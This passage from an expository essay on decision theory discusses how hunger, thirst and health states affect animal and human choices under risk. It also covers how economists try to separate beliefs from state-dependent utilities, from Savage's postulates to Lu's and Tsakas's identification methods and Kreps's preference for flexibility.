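Schuck-Paim and colleagues explain the shift by supposing that extra food benefits a hungry bird more than a well-fed one. A hungry bird then loses more by choosing two units over five, and they assume that birds make a mistake less often when they lose more by it. They also suggest that well-fed birds may pay less attention. The well-fed birds took longer to start pecking, which confirms that the feeding changed their motivation, but we cannot tell from this which explanation is right.

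### What can six birds show?

The result without decoys is fairly convincing, and it holds if we leave out the one bird whose preferences had not settled (p = 0.003). The other two results are weaker. A p-value of 0.06 misses the usual threshold, and one of 0.677 does not show that the decoys had no effect. By the standard calculation, a test with six birds has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift only if its average size is about one and a half times its standard deviation across birds, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate decoy effect.

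The argument also depends on a difference between the two groups of six, which Schuck-Paim and colleagues did not test. They avoided comparing groups because starlings vary widely in how much energy they need. A rough calculation from their published statistics suggests the difference would not have been significant at the 5 per cent level, assuming the shifts varied as much among the birds in one group as in the other. The group with equalised intake was also better fed, because the researchers raised its intake in both treatments to the most a bird could earn with the slow decoy.

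Two further comparisons support the hunger explanation. When intake differed between the two treatments, the gap in food eaten grew during each session, so a gap in preference caused by hunger should have grown too. It did (p = 0.006), and the researchers found no such trend when they equalised intake (p = 0.32). They also compared trials with and without the decoy within a treatment, where the birds had eaten the same amount, and found no significant difference in preference. This comparison again relies on six birds in each group.

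*Regularity*, a weak form of independence, requires that adding an option to a menu never increases how often the chooser takes one of the others. In the group of birds whose intake differed, the quick option had a larger share of choices on the three-option menu with the slow decoy than on the two-option menu in the low-intake treatment (p = 0.049). An analyst who didn't know that the birds' hunger also differed between the two menus could easily have called them irrational.

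Schuck-Paim and colleagues suspect the same problem in earlier experiments. In one, grey jays chose between one raisin a short way into a tube and three raisins further in, where the risk presumably felt greater. Jays that had previously chosen between identical single raisins were more willing to go for the three than jays that had previously chosen between one raisin and three. The original explanation was that the jays judged the options against their earlier choices. But the first group had collected about 25 raisins before the test and the second about 62, so the first may just have needed the food more.

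Hunger is a less convincing explanation for another of their examples, in which a poor third type of flower changed how hummingbirds chose between two better ones. The two better flowers yielded 81.9 and 92.0 joules a second, and the poor one 59.5. If the birds made a fifth of their visits to the poor flower and split the rest evenly, their average rate of energy gain would have fallen by only about 6 per cent. Schuck-Paim and colleagues ask for further analysis of this case and don't claim that hunger explains every inconsistency in animal choice.

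Researchers also cannot easily correct for hunger after the fact, because the direction of its effect is hard to predict. The hungrier starlings leaned towards the larger, later reward, but in other experiments hunger has made animals more impatient.

### Hungry when learning, or hungry when choosing?

In the starling experiment, birds in the low-intake treatment were hungrier both when they learned about the options and when they chose. In *Testing cognitive models of decision-making*, Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro (2022) review experiments, most from their own laboratory, that separate hunger during learning from hunger during choice.

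In one experiment, starlings learned about one stimulus only when hungry and another only after the researchers had fed them. When the birds later chose between the two, they preferred the one they had learned about when hungry, whether they were hungry or fed at the time of the choice. Food came 10 seconds after they pecked the stimulus they had learned about when fed, and 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds after they pecked the other, depending on the treatment. The birds accepted some extra delay to get the stimulus they preferred, but their preference depended on how long the extra delay was.

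*Modeling the Violation of Reward Maximization and Invariance in Reinforcement Schedules* describes an experiment that varied effort instead of hunger. Starlings had to make sixteen one-metre flights for one reward and four for an otherwise identical one. When the researchers later offered both without the flights, the birds preferred the one that had required more flights. Kacelnik and colleagues report that birds that had instead waited longer for one reward than for another were later indifferent between them.

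They call the general effect *state-dependent valuation learning*. When an animal experiences an option, it assigns the option a value based on how much the outcome benefits it at the time, and it later chooses by comparing the stored values. For example, under the homeostatic model's squared-deficit drive, two units of food bring a reward of 20 to a bird that is 6 units short, but only 8 to a bird that is 3 units short. A bird that learned about red when it was 6 units short and about green when it was 3 units short will remember red as worth 20 and green as worth 8, and will choose red whatever its present deficit.

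In symbols, such an animal does not compare the current rewards r(H_t, K) of the options. It compares

V(x) = the average of r(H_τ, K_x) over its past encounters τ with option x.

An analyst can therefore misinterpret the bird's choices even if she records how hungry it is when it chooses. She will find that hunger at that moment has no effect on the choice between red and green, and conclude that the bird's tastes don't depend on hunger. She may also conclude that red brings better food. To interpret the choice correctly, she needs to know how hungry the bird was when it learned about each colour.

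Kacelnik and colleagues report similar results in pigeons, fish and grasshoppers, though much of the evidence comes from the same circle of researchers. Stored values could arise from the learning that reward prediction errors are thought to drive. In *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, a simulated learner whose prediction errors depended on its bodily state also came to prefer whichever action it had learned while deprived, regardless of its state when tested.

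However, the finding that hunger at the time of choice had no effect is less informative than it seems, because both stimuli led to food and hunger makes food more valuable whichever stimulus brings it. Even a bird that chose only by its current hunger would have had no reason to switch from one to the other. Hunger could more easily have affected choice in the treatments with unequal delays, since a hungry bird might mind waiting more than a fed one. But the experiment did not test whether current hunger affects choices between different things, such as food and water.

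The decoy study's results are compatible with state-dependent valuation learning. The researchers changed the key colours between treatments, so each bird had to learn the values again, and in the low-intake treatment it did so when hungrier. It would then remember a bigger difference between five units and two, and choose the large option more often. Stored values should have settled after fifteen sessions of training, so they are a weaker explanation for the effect's growth within each session, which suggests that current hunger also affected the birds' choices. But the birds continued to sample single options throughout each session, so their stored values could have kept changing as they ate. To find out whether current hunger had an effect, researchers would have to train birds in the low-intake treatment and test them on the same colours after a good meal.

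### A cue for salt that rats had learned to avoid

Rats can respond sensibly to a need they have never had before, which they could not do if they relied only on stored values. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested this with salt. They repeatedly inserted a metal lever into a rat's cage just before giving the rat a taste as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found the taste disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium, which had never happened to them before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped at it and gnawed it, although they had not yet tasted strong salt in their new state.

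The rats must have learned that the lever meant *salt* and reacted to this according to their current need. Their stored values should have kept them away from the lever, because everything they had learned about the taste was bad. This would still be true if a need magnified the stored value. Doubling a value of −10 gives −20, and no positive multiplier will make it attractive.

The experiment suits the question because the rats are very unlikely to have already learned that salt is good when they lack it. Laboratory animals almost never run short of sodium, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* points out. The same paper describes earlier evidence that cues for salt, including sounds, sights and sour or bitter tastes, turn from negative to positive when rats need sodium. In the 1980s, the psychologist Frederick Toates suggested that a learned cue combines with the animal's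 current state to produce motivation. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* compares this to the way food itself becomes more pleasant when we are hungry.

The results for the rats and the starlings may differ because their tasks differed. Both of the starlings' options led to food, so a change in hunger favoured neither. Lack of sodium changes the value of salt but not of most other things, so a rat that takes its present state into account has good reason to treat the lever differently.

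How quickly a measured preference changes with need may also depend on the kind of behaviour measured. The starlings pecked keys to obtain food, but the rats had not learned to press the lever for salt, because during training the salt came whatever they did. Their jumping and gnawing showed that the lever attracted them, not that they expected to get salt by working for it. An animal's attraction to a cue may change as soon as its needs do, while the value it attaches to an action changes only after it has tried the outcome again in its new state. If so, two measurements on the same animal on the same day could indicate opposite preferences.

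Neither an animal's current state nor its state during learning is always enough to infer its preferences from its choices. A starling that relied only on stored values would choose between food and water the same way whether it was hungry or thirsty, which would endanger its survival. If it relied only on its current state, it would have no reason to prefer a stimulus just because it had been hungry when it first learned about it. Analysts should record both states where possible, and should be wary of assuming that a result for two sources of the same food will hold for choices between options that meet different needs.

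### Do thirsty animals gamble?

If hunger or thirst changes how willing an agent is to gamble, a utility scale measured with lotteries will differ between states, even for rewards it always ranks in the same order.

According to a well-known prediction in biology, the *budget rule*, a hungry animal should seek risk when a safe choice cannot meet its needs, and otherwise avoid it. *Metabolic State Alters Economic Decision Making under Risk in Humans* (Symmonds, Emmanuel et al., 2010) describes Stephens's version of the rule. Suppose a bird needs 10 seeds to survive the night, and can feed at a patch that always yields 8 or at one that yields 4 or 12 with equal probability. It is sure to starve at the safe patch, so it should gamble. If it needs only 6 seeds, the safe patch guarantees its survival and the gamble halves its chances, so it should choose the safe patch.

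Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, found the opposite. Their mice chose between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a larger reward, with the same average payoff. Well-fed mice were indifferent between the levers, but after food or water deprivation they preferred the safe one. Leblond and colleagues concluded that their results falsify the budget rule. This may be too strong, because the rule predicts gambling only when the safe option is not enough to survive, and laboratory animals may never be in that position.

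Yamada, Tymula and colleagues (2013), in *Thirst-dependent risk preferences in monkeys identify a primitive form of wealth*, treated the water in a monkey's body as a kind of wealth. They offered monkeys gambles for water and tracked their thirst through the concentration of their blood. The monkeys avoided risk more as they became thirstier. In *Trait and State-Dependent Risk Attitude of Monkeys*, two monkeys similarly became keener on risk as rewards accumulated during a session, and a third became less averse to it. But thirst is not the only thing that changes in such sessions, because a monkey that has drunk more has also worked longer and won more.

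These findings are a problem for the homeostatic model with a single need, which predicts that thirst makes animals *less* averse to risk. Under the squared-deficit drive, an animal 4 units short would accept about 1.2 units of water for certain in place of an even chance of 4 units or none. An animal 20 units short would want about 1.9, close to the gamble's average of 2. Changing the exponent on the deficit does not reverse this prediction as long as the animal dislikes risk at all.

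But a monkey's attitude to risk also depends on how researchers measure it. *Nonhuman gamblers* describes an experiment in which macaques chose between two targets by looking at one of them. One target always gave the same amount of juice, and the other gave more or less at random. The monkeys strongly preferred the random target whatever their internal state, even when the chance of the larger amount fell from 50 to 30 per cent, so that it gave less juice on average. Heilbronner and Hayden (2013), in *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys*, argue that the task produces this preference for risk, mainly through tiny stakes, rapid repetition and odds that the animal has to learn from experience. They think such features can easily outweigh an animal's underlying attitude to risk. If so, a measured effect of thirst may apply only to the task used to measure it.

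### Do hungry people?

Symmonds and colleagues tested 19 men on three mornings, each a week apart. They measured risk-taking after a 14-hour fast, straight after a meal of about 2,000 calories, and an hour after the meal, in an order that varied between the men. Each time, the men chose one lottery from each of the same 200 pairs of lotteries for money. They took the riskier lottery 37.4 per cent of the time when fasting and 2.8 percentage points more often just after eating. An even chance of £30 or nothing was worth about £8.45 to them when fasting and £9.40 just after eating. An hour after the meal, the difference in the share of risky choices was no longer significant.

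The same experiment also produced an opposing result. An hour after the meal, the men whose levels of ghrelin, a hormone that signals hunger, had fallen most tended to have become more cautious, while those with a small fall tended to have become more adventurous. So the study can support the claim that eating makes people bolder or that it makes them more careful, depending on which measure of hunger we use.

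In *State Dependent Valuation*, Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013) tested 55 people once after a full meal and once after four hours without food or drink. Participants chose between a small, certain amount of money, snacks or water and a lottery for a larger amount. They then had to stay in the laboratory for two hours with only the food and water they had won. They chose the lottery 49 per cent of the time when deprived and 45 per cent when sated. The difference was significant for food and water but not for money (p = 0.064), although a fitted utility function gave a significant difference for money too. Under that function, a 50 per cent chance of winning $10 was worth about $3.10 to the average participant when sated and $3.40 when deprived.

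Levy and colleagues think this average hides opposite effects, because deprivation seemed to make cautious people bolder and bold people more cautious. By their fitted line, someone who took 30 per cent of the lotteries when sated would take about 41 per cent when deprived, while someone who took 80 per cent would take about 67. Part of this would happen even if deprivation had no effect, because a person who gambles unusually often on one day will tend to gamble less on another. The researchers answer that chance alone would not have made people more alike when deprived, and the spread between people was about a fifth smaller. But they tested this by treating 1,000 resamples of their data as separate observations. That makes even a trivial difference look highly significant, so their p-value of less than 0.001 is not good evidence of convergence.

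Geysen, Brands and colleagues (2026), in *Human risk taking and metabolic state*, expected hungry people to take more risks but found no clear effect. They had 37 men choose between €20 for certain and a stated chance of a larger amount, once after more than eight hours without food and once a couple of hours after a meal.

| Study | Time without food in the hungry condition | Risky choices when hungry | Risky choices when fed |
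|---|---|---|---|
| Symmonds and colleagues | 14 hours | 37.4% | 40.2% just after the meal |
| Levy and colleagues | 4 hours | 49% | 45% |
| Geysen and colleagues | About 8½ hours | 39% (median) | 45% (median) |

Geysen and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 0.31, meaning their data were about three times as likely if fasting made no difference as under the alternative they tested. This is moderate evidence of no effect, but the study may have been too small to be conclusive. They calculated that 33 participants were enough to detect an effect of 0.35, the average from two earlier studies. If the 0.35 is in standard deviations, as is usual for comparisons within the same people, the standard formula gives about 66 participants.

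These experiments suggest that a missed meal changes how often people gamble for money by a few percentage points at most, and researchers have not established in which direction. We can infer little from them about severe hunger. Some of hunger's other effects in the same experiments were larger, so the small change in gambling for money does not show that hunger does not affect preferences. When Levy and colleagues offered participants a choice between a small, certain sum of money and a chance of food, 4 per cent chose the chance of food every time when sated, and 14 per cent did when deprived.

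How people learn the odds may explain some of the disagreement. In *Gambling on an empty stomach*, van Swieten, Bogacz and Manohar (2023) gave 32 people one task that stated the odds in numbers and another in which they had to learn the risks from experience. Hunger changed their preferences only in the second task. Animals always have to learn the odds, so this could help explain why hunger and thirst seem to affect animals' choices more than people's. Geysen and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the mixed results in people, though Symmonds and colleagues and Levy and colleagues both found small effects with stated odds.

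An effect that appears only with learned risks is also ambiguous. Hunger could change how willing people are to gamble, or it could change what they learn from wins and losses, as it seems to do in starlings. To tell these apart, researchers could teach people the odds when they are fed and test them when they are hungry. They would also have to decide how to measure hunger, because a meta-analysis cited by Geysen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between ghrelin levels and how hungry people say they feel.

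## Can choices show that something is worth more in one state than in another?

Most people would say that a sandwich is worth more to someone who is hungry than to someone who has just eaten. This compares the value of one thing in two states. People don't normally reveal such comparisons when they choose, because they are in only one state at a time.

As with the diner's table of utilities, an analyst can compare numbers only within a state. Offering Ana lotteries over food when she is hungry, and again after lunch, doesn't help, because each set of lotteries leaves its own scale and origin open. If u(x,s) rationalises all her choices, then so does

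a_s + b_s · u(x,s),

with any number a_s and any positive number b_s for each state.

Prices alone don't show whether something is worth more in one state than in another. Suppose Ana would pay 8 dollars for a sandwich when hungry and 2 dollars when sated. The sandwich is worth four times as much to her when hungry only if a dollar is worth the same to her in both states. That assumption is plausible for a missed meal, since she can spend the dollar next week, but less so for an illness that lasts for years. A sick person may have less use for money because she can no longer travel, or more use for it because she needs help at home.

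The starlings that preferred whichever stimulus they had learned about when hungry came closer to comparing what food was worth to them in different states. But we can conclude that food was worth more to them when they were hungry only if we assume that they store the value of each reward and later compare the stored values on a single scale.

### Betting on one's own health

Bets seem to avoid this problem, because Ana can decide today how to divide money between a future in which she is sick and one in which she is well. Her future health is then a state of the world, and she considers both possibilities at once.

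Suppose she is indifferent between a ticket that pays 4 dollars if she is sick next week and one that pays 1 dollar if she is well. The sums are small, so we can treat the value of money as proportional to the amount. Here are two explanations of her indifference:

- She thinks sickness has a probability of 0.2 and values money equally in both states. The tickets are worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
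- She thinks sickness has a probability of 0.5 and values a dollar a quarter as much when she is sick. The tickets are worth 0.5 × 4 × 0.25 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

There are infinitely many others. Let p(s) be Ana's probability for state s, and let f(s) be what a bet pays in that state. If she maximises expected utility, the bet is worth Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s), s) to her. Now take any other probabilities q(s) that are positive in every state, and define a new utility function

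w(x,s) = [p(s)/q(s)] · u(x,s).

When we multiply w by q, the q cancels, so

Σ_s q(s) · w(f(s), s) = Σ_s p(s) · u(f(s), s).

Every bet has the same value under both descriptions, so choices among bets cannot show which is correct. In Ana's case, if the probability of being sick changes from 0.2 to 0.5 and the probability of being well from 0.8 to 0.5, the utility of money must be multiplied by 0.4 when she is sick and by 1.6 when she is well. This gives the one-to-four ratio in the second explanation.

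Her bets do show how p(s) · u(x,s), the product of belief and utility, compares between states. If a fair coin determined whether she fell ill, and she knew this, her indifference would show that a dollar is worth a quarter as much to her in sickness as in health. Without such outside information about her beliefs, the analyst can't separate them from her utilities.

Paying Ana to state her probability accurately doesn't help either. Experimenters often use a *quadratic scoring rule*, which pays a fixed sum minus a penalty that grows with the square of the error. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, shows that this reward is a bet, so it has the same ambiguity. If the second explanation is true, Ana will report a probability of 0.2 although she believes 0.5, because penalties matter less to her in the state where she has less use for money.

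Tsakas (2022) notes in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* that some theorists have considered this harmless. Both explanations predict that Ana will buy the same tickets, so an analyst who only wants to predict her bets can use either. But people often want to know someone's beliefs for other reasons. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, Baccelli (2015) imagines consulting a local expert about who will win a foreign election. She expects a certain candidate to win, but thinks his victory would be such a disaster that no payment would matter to her afterwards. She therefore won't bet on him, and anyone who takes her bets as a forecast will expect him to lose. We may also need to know the value of money in each state, for instance to work out how much health insurance would be best for Ana.

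### Why does Savage's theory give a single belief?

Savage's theory derives a utility function and a single set of probabilities from a person's preferences between acts. Two of his postulates limit how those preferences can vary with the state. One requires her to rank consequences in the same order whichever event occurs, except for events that make no difference to her. The other requires that if she would rather bet on one event than another for one prize, she would also do so for any other prize.

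Ana satisfies both postulates under either explanation. She always prefers more money to less, and for any prize she would rather bet on being well than on being sick. Together with Savage's other postulates, these two guarantee that some utility function that does not depend on the state fits her bets, and that only one set of probabilities goes with it. Savage gets a unique belief by assuming that this function also describes how she values money, which the postulates don't guarantee.

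Baccelli illustrates the problem with Mr Smith, a character from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her, and we want to infer from his bets how likely he thinks each outcome is. If she lives, x dollars are worth x to him. The table shows four ways he might react to her death.

| If she dies, he would be | Value to him of x dollars | What an analyst would infer from his bets |
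|---|---|---|
| Cautious | √x | No consistent ranking of events by likelihood |
| Ascetic | −x | Her death is less likely than an impossible event |
| Devastated | The same for every x | Her death has a probability of zero |
| Downhearted | x/2 | Her death has a probability of one third, though he believes one half |

The analyst can tell from the cautious husband's choices that something is wrong. Suppose he thinks his wife has an even chance of survival, and he can bet either on her death or on an event that has a 10 per cent chance and occurs only if she lives. For a prize of 100 dollars he prefers the second bet, because 0.1 × 100 = 10 is more than 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of 9 dollars he prefers to bet on her death, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 is less than 0.5 × √9 = 1.5. This reversal violates Savage's postulate about prizes, and the ascetic husband violates the one about consequences.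 But the devastated and downhearted husbands satisfy all of Savage's postulates, so the analyst gets a wrong answer and cannot tell from their choices that it is wrong.

The probability we infer from a person's bets can depend even on the choice of currency. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1990) discusses cases in which exchange rates depend on the state. Suppose a euro will be worth 1 dollar if an event occurs and 2 dollars if it doesn't, and a bettor is indifferent between 1 dollar if it occurs and 1 dollar if it doesn't. If we assume that a dollar is equally valuable to her in both states, she gives the event a probability of one half. But she must also be indifferent between 1 euro if it occurs and half a euro if it doesn't. If we instead assume that a euro is equally valuable to her in both states, the probability is one third.

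Savage replied to Aumann by describing the consequences more finely, so that "50 dollars with my wife alive" and "50 dollars with my wife dead" are different consequences. This is the redescription strategy again, and it creates a problem because his theory requires preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including one in which Mr Smith receives "50 dollars with my wife alive" when the operation has killed her. Savage admitted that "the problem is serious", but he was willing to accept it until someone found a better approach.

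### Letting the agent change the odds

Several economists have since tried to find one. Their methods all require further evidence about the agent. Another possible source of such evidence is the choices an agent makes in advance between menus.

In 1961 Jacques Drèze proposed studying people who can influence which state occurs. Suppose Ana takes precautions when she has money riding on staying well, and then puts her chance of sickness at 0.2. When she holds a ticket that pays out if she is sick, she doesn't bother, and puts the chance at 0.5. A rival description would have to multiply her probability of sickness by some number a and her probability of health by some number b, and divide the utilities by the same numbers. Since probabilities must add up to one in both situations,

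0.2a + 0.8b = 1 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 1.

The only solution is a = b = 1, so no alternative explanation remains. The first equation alone would also allow a = 2.5 and b = 0.625, which give the even odds of the second explanation.

Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, proves a general version of this result. It holds if the agent's bets involve as many linearly independent sets of probabilities as there are states, meaning that none of these sets is a weighted combination of the others. His proof assumes that the effort of influencing the state doesn't itself lower the agent's utility, or lowers it by the same amount whatever she does. It also assumes that the value of money to her may depend on the state but not on which bet she holds. If her utilities could change with every bet, the original problem would recur for each bet.

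This method doesn't work for Mr Smith, who cannot affect the operation. Tsakas points out that it also doesn't work for beliefs about something that has already happened.

### Asking people to imagine the state

Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's solution is to ask people about hypothetical lotteries that specify both the prize and the state. We could ask Ana to imagine that sickness and health each have a probability of one half, and to compare two prospects:

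- If she is sick, she has 4 extra dollars. If she is well, she has nothing extra.
- If she is sick, she has nothing extra. If she is well, she has 1 extra dollar.

Because the question states the probabilities, her own estimate of the risk should not affect her answer. If she is indifferent, then 4 dollars when she is sick are worth as much to her as 1 dollar when she is healthy. Her real bets then imply that she thinks the probability of sickness is 0.5. If she values money equally in both states, she will strongly prefer the first prospect.

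This assumes that Ana accepts the stated probabilities. To justify the assumption from her preferences, we also need to ask her to compare prospects with different chances of sickness, such as "certainly sick, with 100 dollars" and "certainly well, with nothing". Baccelli reports a proof that beliefs are not uniquely identified without such comparisons. These comparisons don't correspond to any real choice, because Ana can't choose between certainly being sick and certainly being well. Schervish and colleagues use a similar kind of hypothetical act, in which an auxiliary experiment determines both the prize and the state.

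The method would work for the cautious, ascetic and downhearted husbands. It wouldn't fully recover the devastated husband's beliefs, but it would show that he refuses to bet on his wife's death because he would be indifferent to money if she died, so the analyst would know not to infer that he considers her death impossible.

### Comparing choices with and without a test

Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, uses real choices but needs many of them. His method compares how often an agent makes each choice when she has more information and when she has less. According to an earlier talk abstract, UC Irvine's *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities* (2016), the method's two main assumptions are that the agent revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule and that the information changes her beliefs but not her tastes.

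Suppose, for example, that Ana bets every week on whether she will be sick the following week. In some weeks she first takes a medical test. The analyst sees which bets she accepts, but not the test results. Without a test, she is always indifferent between 4 dollars if sick and 1 dollar if well. With a test, her point of indifference varies. The table shows what she must believe each time under the two explanations.

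| Weeks | Amount if sick that she finds as good as 1 dollar if well | Probability of sickness if money is worth the same in both states | Probability of sickness if money is worth a quarter as much when sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 4 dollars | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Test, 32% of the time | 1 dollar | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Test, 68% of the time | 16 dollars | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| *Average with a test* | | *0.20* | *0.39* |

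Someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect a test to move her beliefs in a particular direction, so her average belief with a test should match her belief without one. The two match under the first explanation. Under the second, taking tests would lower her average estimate of the risk from 0.50 to 0.39, so the analyst can reject that explanation. The analyst can reject any other fixed ratio between the values of money in the two states for the same reason.

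Lu shows that choices under two levels of information are enough to identify both beliefs and utilities if one level is strictly more informative than the other. If the analyst already knows how accurate the information is, one level is enough. Suppose the test is positive in 80 per cent of the weeks before Ana is sick and 20 per cent of the other weeks. Only a 0.2 probability of sickness then implies positive results in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 32 per cent of weeks.

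The method works only if Ana is right about how often she gets sick. Suppose she is sick in a fifth of weeks but thinks she is sick in half of them, and she values money a quarter as much when sick as when healthy. She would make exactly the choices in the table, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that she values money equally in both states.

The method also requires many choices, which limits its use. Lu suggests using it to detect bias in hiring, lending and medical advice, where the same person makes many similar decisions. As Tsakas notes, the method cannot identify beliefs about a single event, such as whether a particular patient will recover.

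### Asking about the drug instead of the recovery

Tsakas's own method is designed to work for single events. His example is a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. Suppose she is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs 10,000 dollars and pays 100,000 if he remains paralysed. If money is equally valuable to her either way, she thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of recovery. But if money is worth much more to her when he is well enough to enjoy it with her, she could think his chance is far lower.

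Tsakas proposes asking her about a *proxy*, something related to the recovery but of no importance to her once she knows whether her husband has recovered. For example, he might be in a trial that randomly gives half the patients a new drug and half a placebo. An experimenter asks her how likely it is that he received the drug if he recovers, and how likely it is if he remains paralysed. The experimenter rewards accuracy on each question only in the state the question is about. The value of money in that state therefore multiplies all her possible rewards equally and doesn't distort her answer.

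Suppose she answers 0.80 if he recovers and 0.40 if he doesn't. If r is her overall probability that he will recover, then

0.80r + 0.40(1 − r) = 0.50,

because she knows that half the patients get the drug. This gives r = 0.25. She therefore assigns a probability of 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05 to his taking the placebo and recovering. The chance that he takes the placebo is 0.50, so her probability of recovery if he takes it is 0.05/0.50 = 0.10. The placebo should make no difference to his chances, so this is also her belief about his recovery without the trial.

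If this woman were also indifferent to the insurance policy, money would have to be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered. The two sets of numbers are separate illustrations, but they show how far a belief inferred from bets could be from the person's actual belief.

The method requires four conditions:

- Once she knows whether he has recovered, she doesn't care which treatment he received.
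- Some outcome of the proxy, here the placebo, leaves her original belief unchanged.
- She knows and accepts the overall probability of the drug.
- She thinks the drug affects his chances. Otherwise her two answers would be the same and tell us nothing about r.

We can test only the last condition with her choices, and only if we assume the first. Tsakas compares this to using instrumental variables in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption with one that is easier to defend. If researchers worry that the placebo might affect the husband, they can use a different proxy, such as whether he carries a gene linked to recovery.

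The inferred chance of recovery can be sensitive to small errors in her answers. If she answered 0.45 instead of 0.40 to the second question, it would fall from 10 per cent to about 6 per cent, and if she answered 0.35, it would rise to about 13 per cent. The questions also require her to reason backwards from the outcome to the treatment, which many people find difficult. Tsakas suggests correcting for errors in how people update their beliefs, but this requires more data.

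If we knew her belief, we could infer from her bets the relative value of an extra dollar in each state. We still couldn't infer how much better off she is when he recovers, because adding a constant to her utility in one state doesn't change how she ranks bets.

### Does a full solution have to go beyond choices?

Baccelli argued in 2015 that choices alone cannot show whether something is worth more in one state than in another, at least for people who cannot influence the events in question. For the devastated and downhearted husbands, different combinations of belief and utility lead to exactly the same bets, so more bets would not help. If money is worth the same to Mr Smith in both states, then he is indifferent, for example, between "50 dollars and his wife has survived" and "50 dollars and his wife has died". Few husbands would be indifferent, but he could be, and his choices could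 not reveal it because nobody can offer him those two options.

The cautious and ascetic husbands choose differently in different states. Methods for inferring beliefs from patterns in such bets require preferences in different states to have something in common. Baccelli gives the example of a person to whom x dollars are worth x, −x, √x or −√x, depending on which of four events occurs. He knew of no method that could infer this person's beliefs from ordinary choices alone. He concluded that economists must either stop trying to identify beliefs or accept evidence about preferences that does not come from choices.

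Lu and Tsakas rely on assumptions about the agent as well as on choices. Tsakas acknowledges that ordinary choice data can't confirm three of his four conditions. Their methods therefore show that an analyst can sometimes replace hypothetical preferences with assumptions that are easier to accept, but not that choices alone are enough.

In a 2019 paper, Baccelli showed that choices can solve the problem for some agents who do not maximise expected utility, even if they have no influence over the state. Economists had come to believe, as he had in his own earlier account, that the problem affects every model of belief equally and that choices can solve it only when agents influence the state. In the *maxmin* model, a person considers several sets of probabilities and judges each bet by the set least favourable to it. Suppose Ana thinks that her chance of sickness is somewhere between 0.2 and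 0.5. She will judge a ticket that pays if she is sick using a 0.2 chance of sickness, and a ticket that pays if she is well using a 0.5 chance. These are the same two sets of probabilities as in the example about precautions, so the same two equations rule out any rival, although she cannot influence her health.

The solution still assumes that the value of money does not depend on which bet she holds. It also makes her beliefs harder to interpret, because the range from 0.2 to 0.5 may reflect her dislike of uncertainty as well as what she thinks is likely. If she maximises expected utility, which many theorists regard as rational, the problem remains unsolved. Baccelli concluded that the problem is more complicated than economists had thought, but just as serious.

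### Is money worth less to people in poor health?

Health insurance is a standard example of a decision where utility may depend on the state. Mononen warns that ignoring this can lead to wrong conclusions about beliefs and wrong predictions about behaviour. *What Good Is Wealth Without Health?* (Finkelstein, Luttmer and Notowidigdo, 2013) measures how much health matters by using reported happiness as a substitute for utility.

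They used data from the Health and Retirement Study, which repeatedly interviews older Americans. They studied people who were no longer working and had health insurance, so that illness would have little effect on their income or medical bills. They then compared how much happiness people with high and low long-term incomes lost as they developed chronic diseases. If illness makes spending less valuable, richer people should lose more happiness, because they spend more.

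Suppose a rich person scores 60 for happiness when healthy and a poor person scores 50, and illness reduces these scores to 48 and 40. The gap shrinks from 10 to 8, so the rich person's extra spending brings a fifth less happiness when both are ill.

Finkelstein and colleagues estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the number of chronic diseases lowers the marginal utility of consumption by 10 to 25 per cent, relative to its value for someone with no chronic disease. If Ana's sickness had the same effect, her indifference between 4 dollars if sick and 1 dollar if well would imply a probability of sickness between about 0.22 and 0.25. That range is close to the 0.2 we get if money is equally valuable in both states, and far from 0.5. So a rough estimate from outside her choices can greatly narrow the range of beliefs that fit them.

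The estimate is valid only if happiness scores measure utility on the same scale in sickness and in health. If illness makes people's answers less sensitive to how well off they are, the gap in reported happiness between rich and poor will shrink even if money is worth as much as before.

Later studies disagree about whether illness makes spending more or less valuable. *Old Age Risks, Consumption, and Insurance* (Blundell, Borella, Commault and De Nardi, 2024) found that older Americans consume less after a temporary decline in health, mostly because illness makes consumption less valuable to them. *Long-Term-Care Utility and Late-in-Life Saving* (Ameriks, Briggs and colleagues, 2020) combined data on wealth with hypothetical questions about needing long-term care, and found that the wish to have money for such care explains a substantial part of what older Americans save.

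These findings may be compatible because the studies looked at different kinds of poor health and different uses of money. Arthritis can make a holiday less enjoyable, while someone who needs help washing and dressing may value money highly because it pays for a carer.

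## Can choices made in advance reveal how preferences will vary?

Ana cannot choose whether to be hungry on Friday, but she can book a restaurant on Monday, before she knows whether she will be. One restaurant serves only steak, another serves only salad, and a third serves both. If she pays extra for the third, she presumably thinks she might want either dish on Friday. Her booking is therefore evidence about her tastes both when she is hungry and when she is not, even though she makes it in only one state.

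### Paying to keep options open

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank menus from which they will later pick one item. If Ana knows on Monday what she will want on Friday, a menu is worth exactly as much to her as its best item. A restaurant that serves both dishes is then exactly as good as the better of the two restaurants that serve only one. Kreps allowed it to be strictly better than either. For someone with a *preference for flexibility*, adding items to a menu never makes it worse, and she may pay for an option she will use only some of the time.

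We can write the value of a menu A in this model as

V(A) = Σ_s p(s) · max_{x in A} u(x, s),

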